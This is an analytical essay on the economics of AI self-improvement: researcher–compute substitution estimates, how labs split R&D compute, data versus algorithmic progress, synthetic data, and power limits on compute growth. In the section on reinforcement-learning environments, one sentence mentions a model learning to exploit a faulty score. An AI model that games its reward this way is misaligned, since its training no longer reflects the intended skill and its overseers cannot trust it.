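If λ is 1, β is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, progress accelerates only in the top row. For progress to accelerate in the bottom row, the self-feedback of algorithms must exceed one, in which case a fixed team of humans could also sustain an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

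These conditions assume that better algorithms multiply researchers but not experiments. If doubling A also let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs would double, R would double whatever the value of σ, and the condition would return to λ > β. Whether this is plausible depends on which experiments researchers need. A more efficient training method reduces the compute needed to reach an old level of capability, so the same chips can run more experiments at that level. But if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number that fit on the chips. This second case is hard to rule out because the LSTM results suggest that the most valuable improvements may not show up in small runs.

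### Why four laboratories give two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assume that each laboratory buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, which implies

ln(C_X/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2.

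The data needed a good deal of guesswork. The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu took average wages from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the remaining gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For p, they used rental prices of the chips each laboratory probably had at the time.

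The two conflicting estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, are based on different definitions of the research input. The first uses compute itself, and the second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to C_X/C_T. The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive.

A hypothetical case shows how the same facts can support both answers. The price of compute halves relative to wages, but the largest training run uses eight times as much compute, so a frontier-sized experiment costs four times as much relative to wages. The laboratory's spending on research compute doubles relative to its spending on staff. In this model, relative spending on an input is proportional to its relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. If the input is compute, the laboratory has shifted its spending towards something that became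 cheaper, which gives a σ of 2, but if the input is experiments, it has shifted towards something that became more expensive, which gives a σ of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
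| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate for compute from 2.58 to 0.89, from above one to below it. The lower estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could well be one, in which case the middle condition would apply. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out one.

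The case for the experiments specification is that if raw compute is the right input, adding training compute to the regression should make no difference, yet it changes the answer completely. But the estimates near zero depend on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the results don't establish whether compute will be a bottleneck.

### Where the laboratories' compute goes

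The assumed third comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI uses similar reports to estimate what that spending paid for. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on what it called training compute. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, one part of a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. Since nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

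Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, used only about a tenth of this. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 40,000 to 100,000 chips between 90 and 165 days. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors before the end of 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

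In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) find that the pattern extends beyond OpenAI, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and it falls to about 12 per cent without that model's final run. All the figures measure money rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably make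 up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

If everything outside the final runs counts as research, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for final training in 2024, not a third as much. An error of that size would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the ratio had stayed the same, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but the ratio does change. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

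The heavy spending shows that laboratories value experiments, but not how well extra researchers could replace them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If the same proportion holds for research, the rest is experimental compute, and σ is one, then holding compute fixed would leave only a third of the return to research, so a return of 1.4 would fall to about 0.47. If σ were 2.58, the same spending shares would be consistent with a loop that compute hardly limited in the long run.

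### Experiments that could decide the matter

The randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose could measure σ if the teams received very different amounts of labour and compute. Increasing labour alone would not identify σ. In the example with γ at 0.5, suppose tenfold labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Compute could be a bottleneck (σ = 0.5 and λ = 1), or substitution could be easier but large teams could duplicate one another's work (σ = 1 and λ = 0.52). To distinguish these cases, some teams would have to receive ten times as much of both labour and compute, which would make their progress ten times as fast in the first case and 3.3 times as fast in the second.

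A different test could show whether small experiments can guide large training runs. Teams could develop algorithms using little compute, and the organisers could then try those algorithms at several larger scales. If the algorithms ranked the same at every scale, researchers could do most of their work in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues have run part of this test by comparing known designs at different scales. But people found those designs while compute was growing, so the comparison cannot show what researchers would find if they expected compute to stay fixed.

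Testing that would take a longer search for improvements under a constant training budget, perhaps by AI agents. METR's NanoGPT experiment is a step in this direction, but we can't tell from a single run on one task whether the agents' progress levelled off because few improvements were left or because the agents were poor at finding them.

AI might also get better at predicting the outcome of a large run from small ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this skill as a multiplier on the number of frontier experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand experiments. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their conditions for acceleration, but one that rose as AI improved would allow more experiments on the same chips and could keep the loop going even with σ below one. To measure this skill, a developer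 would have to record its models' predictions before each large run and compare them with the results.

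## How much data contributes and whether AI can supply its own

In the additive formula, data contributes βu_D to the feedback, where β is the exponent of data and u_D is its response to AI capability. If either is zero, data adds nothing to the feedback, however much of it a laboratory owns. People write most text for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is, so their text can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback. Data strengthens the feedback only if better AI produces it or earns the money to buy it.

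Jafari and colleagues conclude that if a model's avoidable error falls no faster than D^(−r) as data D grows, the effective exponent of data is at most (1 − ρ)(β − r), or zero if r exceeds β. Here 1 − ρ is their discount for diminishing returns. With β at 0.4 and ρ at 0.2, the limit is 0.24 if r is 0.1 and 0.08 if r is 0.3. A smaller r raises the limit, but they also argue that a very small r makes blow-up less likely. These two claims contradict each other, and Jafari and colleagues don't measure β or r.

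Scaling laws give measured exponents for the level of a model's loss, not for the pace of improvement. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data, D, is proportional to D^(−0.28), so doubling the data cuts that part by about 18 per cent. The formula adds this part to the part that depends on model size, whereas Jafari and colleagues multiply their inputs. The difference matters when data stops growing, because in the Chinchilla formula making models larger then brings smaller and smaller gains. A shortage of data therefore reduces the contribution of compute as well as that of data.

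### Algorithmic progress or data progress

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of the progress that extra compute does not explain comes from better data. Researchers usually credit all of that progress to algorithms. Qwen3, a language model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. It includes much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Millidge bases this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and accepts that new architectures and optimisers have recently begun to contribute more.

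As a test, Millidge also suggests training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. The experimenters chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. Since losses on different texts are not comparable, the experimenters compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

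Measured in compute, the gains from recipes and data overlap heavily, although the essay calls them mostly independent because a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the essay reports a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. A laboratory that already had the 2025 data would reduce the compute it needs by only a further factor of 1.25 by adopting the 2025 recipe. If we divide the overlap equally, data accounts for 72 per cent of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale.

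Data may have mattered less at the frontier. The essay points out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and that model research mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible. The experiment also starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs, the largest scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

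According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it makes a given amount of data go further. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. Their argument is compatible with Millidge's claim, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose capability depends on the number of tokens multiplied by how much a model learns from each one. Better learning methods and better text both raise the second factor, so a researcher who counts tokens without assessing their quality cannot tell which of the two improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes both kinds of improvement in "software progress" and says that the more common name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer.

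Crediting progress to data instead of algorithms does not change the amount of past progress, but it can change the feedback exponent. In this invented example, an analyst first credits algorithms with a contribution of 0.50, then moves 60 per cent of it to data.

| Assumption | Algorithms | Data | Other terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the credit goes to algorithms | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
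| 60% goes to data, which responds to capability as strongly as algorithms did | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 60% goes to data, which responds a third as strongly | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Moving credit from algorithms to data doesn't by itself change the total, which falls below one only if better AI is worse at producing data than at producing algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could easily test ways of selecting text by training small models on each selection, which favours the second row. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pretraining text to give only a one-time boost, because a fixed collection contains only so much good text. They think the supply of data for later stages of training can grow more easily, and that AI could help produce it.

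Millidge is more doubtful about those later stages. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for one skill after another. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers coded specialists' knowledge by hand. Progress will be slow and expensive if it depends on this work, and Millidge takes the need for such work as a sign that current systems lack some essential ability to learn. The data may also raise benchmark scores more than general ability. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

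### Repeated and low-quality text

A laboratory that runs out of new text can train on the same text again, but a model learns less from each additional pass. The next table uses an invented rate, with each pass worth half as much as the one before. The last column applies this rate to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28.

| Passes over the same text | Effective data | Exponent over the latest doubling |
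|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 0.02 |

The number of tokens processed and the compute both double from row to row, but the tokens contain less and less that the model has not already learned. Low-quality text has a similar effect. If new tokens teach a model only a fifth as much as existing ones, doubling the number of tokens raises effective data by 20 per cent, and the exponent falls to about 0.07.

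Developers therefore have to trade quality against quantity when they filter text. Suppose a collection contains 100 units of text, of which 10 are worth 1 each and the other 90 are worth 0.2 each. A small run that processes only 10 units should use the good ones, which are worth 10 in total, because a random 10 would be worth 2.8 on average. A large run that processes 100 units gets 28 from one pass over the whole collection, but less than 20 from ten passes over the good units, at the rate in the table. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, heavy filtering at the frontier would force developers to make dozens of passes over the same text, which in practice works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Better data therefore probably helps large runs by less than the 12-fold gain in small ones.

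### How much human text is left

The current version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the public web contains the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens of usable human text. If training sets keep growing as they have, its median forecast is that developers will be using all of it in 2028. Training a model on the whole stock without overtraining would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, which implies about 21 trillion parameters.

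Overtraining means training a model on more text than would be best for its size. This wastes some training compute, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that current frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. At that ratio, a model with only 0.2 trillion parameters would use the whole stock of text, and training it would take 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that level more than three years sooner. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) also reports that overtraining could bring forward the date when the stock runs out, from 2028 to 2026.

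Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because larger models could still reduce the loss. The Chinchilla formula, extrapolated far beyond the runs it describes, gives a reducible loss of about 0.046 for a 21-trillion-parameter model trained on the whole stock of text. Roughly three quarters of that loss is due to limited data and one quarter to limited model size, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about a quarter of it. One per cent more data would lower the reducible loss by 0.21 per cent, and one per cent more parameters would lower it by 0.09 per cent.

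The forecast also covers only public text written by people. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and ways of checking answers more than it needs large amounts of text. A laboratory might therefore use up the public text on the web and still find plenty of useful training data.

### Data that AI can make for itself

The simplest way for AI to supply its own data is to have a model write text and then train the next model on it. If each model learns only from such text, rare knowledge disappears over several generations, even if every sentence is correct. For example, if a phrase makes up one in a million of the phrases a model writes, a sample of a million phrases has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the phrase, and neither can its successors. Keeping the original human text in the training set prevents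 this loss, but the synthetic text then adds little that is new.

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* argues that synthetic text is less varied than human text and that outside narrow fields nobody can reliably verify its quality. The second objection is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts and the laboratory keeps only the correct solutions, the filtered set is better than the model's usual output, because the checker has added information that the model did not have.

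More capable models also produce more of this data. If the next model solves the same problems in half its attempts, the same compute yields five times as many correct solutions, so u_D is positive. But the success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, and a model learns little from problems it always solves. To keep u_D positive, a laboratory needs a steady supply of harder problems whose answers it can still check.

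Reinforcement-learning environments supply some of these problems. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Millidge describes laboratories using detailed copies of shopping and travel websites, computer terminals and file systems, along with recordings of people doing the same tasks. Cunningham and colleagues say that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and that AI could help design them. If it does, better models would produce better training tasks for their successors without people having to write more text. Scoring is the difficult part, because a model that learns to exploit a faulty score produces plenty of data about the wrong skill.

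### Adding synthetic data to real data

Jafari and colleagues combine the two kinds of data as

D_eff = D_real + ρ_syn × D_synth,

where ρ_syn is the value of a synthetic token relative to a real one. Suppose a laboratory has 100 trillion tokens of each kind and ρ_syn is 0.3. Its effective data is 130 trillion tokens, of which real text supplies 77 per cent. If real text grows at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year and synthetic text at 70 per cent, effective data grows by

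0.77 × 10 + 0.23 × 70 = 24 per cent a year.

The growth rate of a sum is always the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by each part's share. If ρ_syn is also changing, its growth rate is added to that of synthetic text in the second term. Jafari and colleagues instead use the unweighted sum of the growth rates of real text, synthetic text and ρ_syn as an upper limit. In the example, this limit is 80 per cent, more than three times the true rate. If capital grew by 70 per cent a year, data's response to capital would be 0.34, but their upper limit would be 1.14.

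The unweighted sum can also be too low. If ρ_syn fell by 50 per cent a year while synthetic text grew by 40 per cent, the three growth rates would add up to zero, but effective data would still grow by more than 5 per cent. A safe upper limit is the growth rate of the faster-growing part, counting any change in ρ_syn as part of synthetic growth.

Over several years, the result depends mainly on whether ρ_syn falls as synthetic text accumulates. If it stays at 0.3, then after five years synthetic text supplies 86 per cent of effective data, which is growing by more than 60 per cent a year. If each doubling of synthetic text halves ρ_syn, the extra text adds nothing, and effective data grows by less than 10 per cent a year. A single measurement of ρ_syn could not distinguish these cases.

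Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate ρ_syn by comparing training with and without the synthetic text, but report no value. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says that laboratories clearly use synthetic data widely, and suggests expanding a small, high-quality collection with synthetic text to check whether a model learns more from the result than from several passes over the original. The answer would also depend on the task. Jafari and colleagues assume that ρ_syn is never above one, which is reasonable for general text of equal quality. But if Millidge is right about Qwen3, a synthetic algebra problem can be worth much more than an average web token to a model that has to do algebra.

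### Data from everyday work

People also create data by using AI and by doing their jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which people and machines generate data as they perform each task. Machines' productivity in a task grows in proportion to D^η, where D is the data accumulated from that task and η is between zero and one. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. In the model, data never loses its value, and in some versions data from one task also helps with others.

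This loop is weak when the stock of machines is fixed. If machines already do all the work, output is K × D^η, where K is capital and D is data, and new data arrives in proportion to output. The feedback exponent is then η, which is below one, so the growth rate of data falls. Farboodi and colleagues find that automation can be fast at first but that the last tasks take a very long time to automate, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks only as a power of time.

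The result changes when the economy invests part of its output in more machines. Capital and data then both grow with output, and, ignoring depreciation, the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is 1 + η. For any η above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if each extra unit of data adds very little.

However, capital supplies most of that total. In the fully automated case, doubling the machines doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines. Capital alone therefore brings the eigenvalue to one, and data only has to raise it slightly further. If one per cent more capital raised output by only 0.8 per cent, perhaps because land or power was scarce, the eigenvalue would be 0.8 + η, and η would have to exceed 0.2. The model also lets productivity rise without limit as data accumulates, because it treats productivity as the inverse of an AI model's loss, which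 Farboodi and colleagues call a substantial assumption, and leaves out the irreducible loss. If that loss limits productivity, η eventually falls to zero.

Data from work may also help some tasks long before others. In one version of the model, a core of data-rich tasks, such as programming, generates data that mostly improves the core. Stronger links within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because the core becomes so productive that it attracts the available capital. This could produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

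Nobody uses AI for tasks it cannot yet do at all, so there are no records of the results to train on. Laboratories therefore hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to create examples. Farboodi and colleagues expect more expert examples and better recording of everyday work to solve this "cold start" problem. They cite a news report that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of how professionals in all fields work on their devices.

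### What laboratories pay for data

Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of how much laboratories spend on data, and suggest building partial ones from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Millidge puts each company's revenue at about $1 billion and believes most of it comes from large AI laboratories. Even if all of it did, the combined $2 billion would be well below the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute in 2024. Millidge thinks spending on data may be growing three- or fourfold a year, as fast as spending on compute, but admits lacking the figures to show it.

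Data could matter a lot even if laboratories spend little on it. Cost shares can be used to estimate elasticities only for inputs that laboratories buy, and laboratories collected most of their web text without paying the people who wrote it. The suppliers' revenue also leaves out the staff and compute that laboratories use to filter text and generate new text. Even complete accounts would not give u_D, because investors fund much of the growth in spending. To measure the part that comes from AI, a laboratory could give each new model the same compute budget for producing training data and compare how much a standard small model learns from each model's data.

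## Whether energy is a separate input or a limit on compute

The last term in Jafari and colleagues' additive formula, α̃u_E, is energy's exponent multiplied by energy's response to capability. In the invented example, it contributed 0.04 of the 0.98 total. Most economic models of AI progress, including Cunningham and colleagues' model, have no separate energy term, and some treat electricity as a cost of compute. AI developers use electricity mainly to run chips, so a formula that includes both energy and compute may count the same input twice.

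### One input counted twice

The number of operations that a laboratory's chips perform is

C = P × h × t,

where P is power in watts (joules per second), h is the number of operations per joule, and t is the running time in seconds. The energy used, E, is P × t, so C = hE. If the pace of improvement depends on compute through C^α and on energy through E^α̃, then

C^α E^α̃ = C^(α+α̃) h^(−α̃).

The negative exponent on h implies that, with compute held fixed, more efficient chips would slow progress. In the invented example α̃ was about 0.067, so a laboratory that halved its electricity use without losing any compute would improve its AI 4.5 per cent more slowly. In reality, using less electricity would not slow the laboratory's progress, and it could spend the money saved on something else. α̃ should therefore be zero once the formula includes compute.

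Researchers could easily count compute's contribution twice if they estimated the exponents for compute and energy separately. Suppose that only compute affects the pace, with an exponent of 0.3 and a response to capability of 0.6, so that it contributes 0.18, and that energy use has always grown three quarters as fast as compute. A regression of the pace on energy alone would give an exponent of 0.3/0.75, or 0.4, and energy's response to capability would be 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Their product is also 0.18, so adding it to the compute term would double the true contribution.

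Energy would need its own term if it did something besides run chips, such as power automated laboratories whose results became training data. A power cut doesn't require a separate term, because it reduces the running time, t, and its effect is therefore already counted in compute.

Jafari and colleagues elsewhere limit compute to a multiple of the available power, but they keep both compute and energy as terms in the sum. When power is the tightest limit, they count its growth twice, once through the limit on compute and once through energy's own response.

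### Energy as a cost

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes energy in the price of compute. The number of operations a dollar can buy is at most the operations per joule multiplied by the joules per dollar. If electricity fell from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for about 10^24 operations on the most efficient chips the model allows. Spreading them over ten years gives a ceiling of 10^23 operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the model's starting value.

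However, the starting value matches an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, working with 16-bit numbers, while the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers, which take much less energy to process. *GATE* also gives a 16-bit ceiling, which reduces the room for improvement to about 10,000-fold.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of compute. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculated that an H100 cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. The share is somewhat larger for a whole data centre, which also has to power cooling and networks. Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $35,000 per chip and drew up to 1,500 watts per chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity would cost at most $6,600 per chip, or 16 per cent of the combined cost of the supercomputer and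 its electricity.

As with chips, though, a shortage makes power matter more than its share of cost suggests. If a laboratory has chips idle for lack of electricity and can't buy more power at any price, compute rises in proportion to power, an elasticity of one.

### Power as a ceiling

In the alternative treatment, the rate of computing is the smaller of two amounts: what the installed chips can do, and what the available power can support, P × h. Extra power adds nothing while chips are scarce. Once power is scarce, extra chips of the same kind add nothing, and compute can grow only through more power or more efficient chips. The response of compute to capability then becomes

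u_C = u_P + u_h,

where u_P and u_h are the responses of power and hardware efficiency.

In the invented example, the total without the energy term is 0.94, of which compute contributes 0.18. Suppose that power becomes scarce and AI does not increase its supply, but AI does help engineers design chips, so that one per cent more capability raises hardware efficiency by 0.1 per cent. The response of compute then falls from 0.6 to 0.1, which reduces its contribution to 0.03 and the total to 0.79. The efficiency gain also costs more than it would without the power limit, because the laboratory has to replace working chips instead of adding new ones beside them.

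Even when energy limits compute, that limit can rise. If utilities added a fifth more capacity each year regardless of AI progress, compute would keep growing, but the growth would come from outside the self-improvement loop.

Jafari and colleagues set too low a limit on how strongly compute can respond to capital. They hold that it cannot respond more strongly than power does (strictly, power divided by the chips' absolute temperature), which leaves out hardware efficiency. That would be right if chips had stopped becoming more efficient, but so far the computing power of the largest clusters has grown considerably faster than their electricity use.

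### How much growth has come from power

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold. Since growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, power supplied

ln 2.0 / ln 2.5 = 0.76,

or about three quarters of the growth. Within the 90 per cent interval for power growth, 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold, the share ranges from 51 to 86 per cent. Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, which would be a further 32 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately.

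Comparing two machines avoids that problem. Summit, the leading system in 2019, needed 13 megawatts (MW), and Colossus needed 300 MW in 2025. The next table adds more recent figures from Epoch AI, which finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in power | Power's share |
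|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5-fold a year | 2.0-fold a year | 76% |
| Summit to Colossus | 57-fold in total | 23-fold in total | 78% |
| Largest single sites since 2024 | 3.3-fold a year | 2.3-fold a year | 70% |

The two recent trends imply that efficiency improves by 43 per cent a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of roughly 40 per cent. But this agreement is weak evidence, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and chip efficiency, according to its method note, *Largest AI Data Center*.

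If the power available to the largest sites stopped growing, efficiency gains of 40 per cent a year would double their compute about every two years instead of every seven months.

Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest runs became 1.4 times as long each year, while the performance of the leading company-owned systems tripled. Together these rates give the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute that other researchers have measured. Longer runs account for almost a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate, because the largest would last 16 months by 2030. Once they stopped lengthening, training compute would grow more slowly unless power or efficiency grew faster.

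### Whether power is holding compute back

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. If past trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought manufacturers could supply the chips and companies could find the money. They also thought a 2 GW system would probably be feasible in 2028, but expected 9 GW at one site to run into severe problems with permits and equipment, and perhaps local opposition.

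The largest sites have so far grown faster than this projection, which put the leading system at 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 could draw 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site 824 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in less than two years.

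Worldwide sales of AI chips do not suggest a general power shortage either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those chips became 40 per cent more efficient each year, the electricity supply needed to run each quarter's purchases grew about 1.8-fold a year. Some buyers may be stockpiling chips they cannot yet run, but they would have little reason to keep increasing their orders at this rate for long.

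Texas provides the clearest evidence that energy limits compute. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large electricity users had asked to connect 474 GW to the state's main grid, and that data centres made up about 90 per cent of the requests. The grid's record demand is 91 GW (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). On 3 August 2026 the governor ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project's finances, ownership, and use of power and water. The grid operator then postponed its study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of applicants.

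The queue greatly exaggerates how much developers will build. At Colossus's cost of about $23 billion per gigawatt, filling 427 GW of data centres with AI chips would take about $10 trillion. Applying is also cheap. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the study, which for a 1 GW site is $50 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the hardware's cost. Many projects may therefore leave the queue without any loss of planned compute, which makes cancellations hard to interpret.

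It is also unclear how strict the pause will be. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy experts doubt the audit will do much to curb growth. But the pause has made approval times unpredictable. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) advises lenders to plan for delays of unknown length, and *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) was still discussing the pause three months after the order.

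Developers can avoid the pause by building elsewhere or by generating their own power. National Law Review notes that the order may not apply to about 50 Texas counties outside the main grid, or to sites that run entirely on their own generators. Mondaq suggests that developers in a hurry consider these options. On-site power may cost more, but most developers could afford it, because even at twice the price of grid power it would raise the five-year cost of a system like Colossus by at most 16 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt that power will stop the growth of compute, as long as manufacturers can deliver enough generators.

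Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, so the power available at one location no longer limits the largest run. The leading company-owned computing systems have had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so a power shortage might first affect experiments and serving customers, both of which also contribute to AI self-improvement.

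By late 2026, grid limits had delayed individual projects but had not visibly slowed the growth of the largest sites. They would be more likely to hold back growth to 9 GW.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a much more distant ceiling. Erasing a bit of information leaves a memory cell in one known state when it could previously have been in either of two. Landauer's principle says that this must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21 because they leave out the factor ln 2, but the slip does not affect their final estimate.) One gigawatt is 10^9 joules a second, so it allows at most

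10^9 / (2.87 × 10^−21) = 3.5 × 10^29

bit erasures a second.

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so a gigawatt of these chips would perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second. Each operation uses 250 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, but the possible gain is smaller than that because an operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation, and a 16-bit operation needs roughly 16 times as many. Even if each operation erased 48,000 bits, the H100 would use about 5,000 times the theoretical minimum energy.

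Engineering limits will stop conventional chips well before they reach that minimum. Transistors need 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store bits reliably, and chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Accounting for both, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, give or take roughly a factor of five.

The most efficient chip listed in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) performed 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule. If efficiency has kept improving by 40 per cent a year, the best chips of late 2026 perform about 4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a further 70-fold gain. At that rate, reaching the limit would take nearly 13 years, though AI that designed better chips could reach it sooner. Once the limit is reached, u_h would fall to zero. Reversible computing,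 which recovers most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, could in principle go further, but it would require very different hardware.

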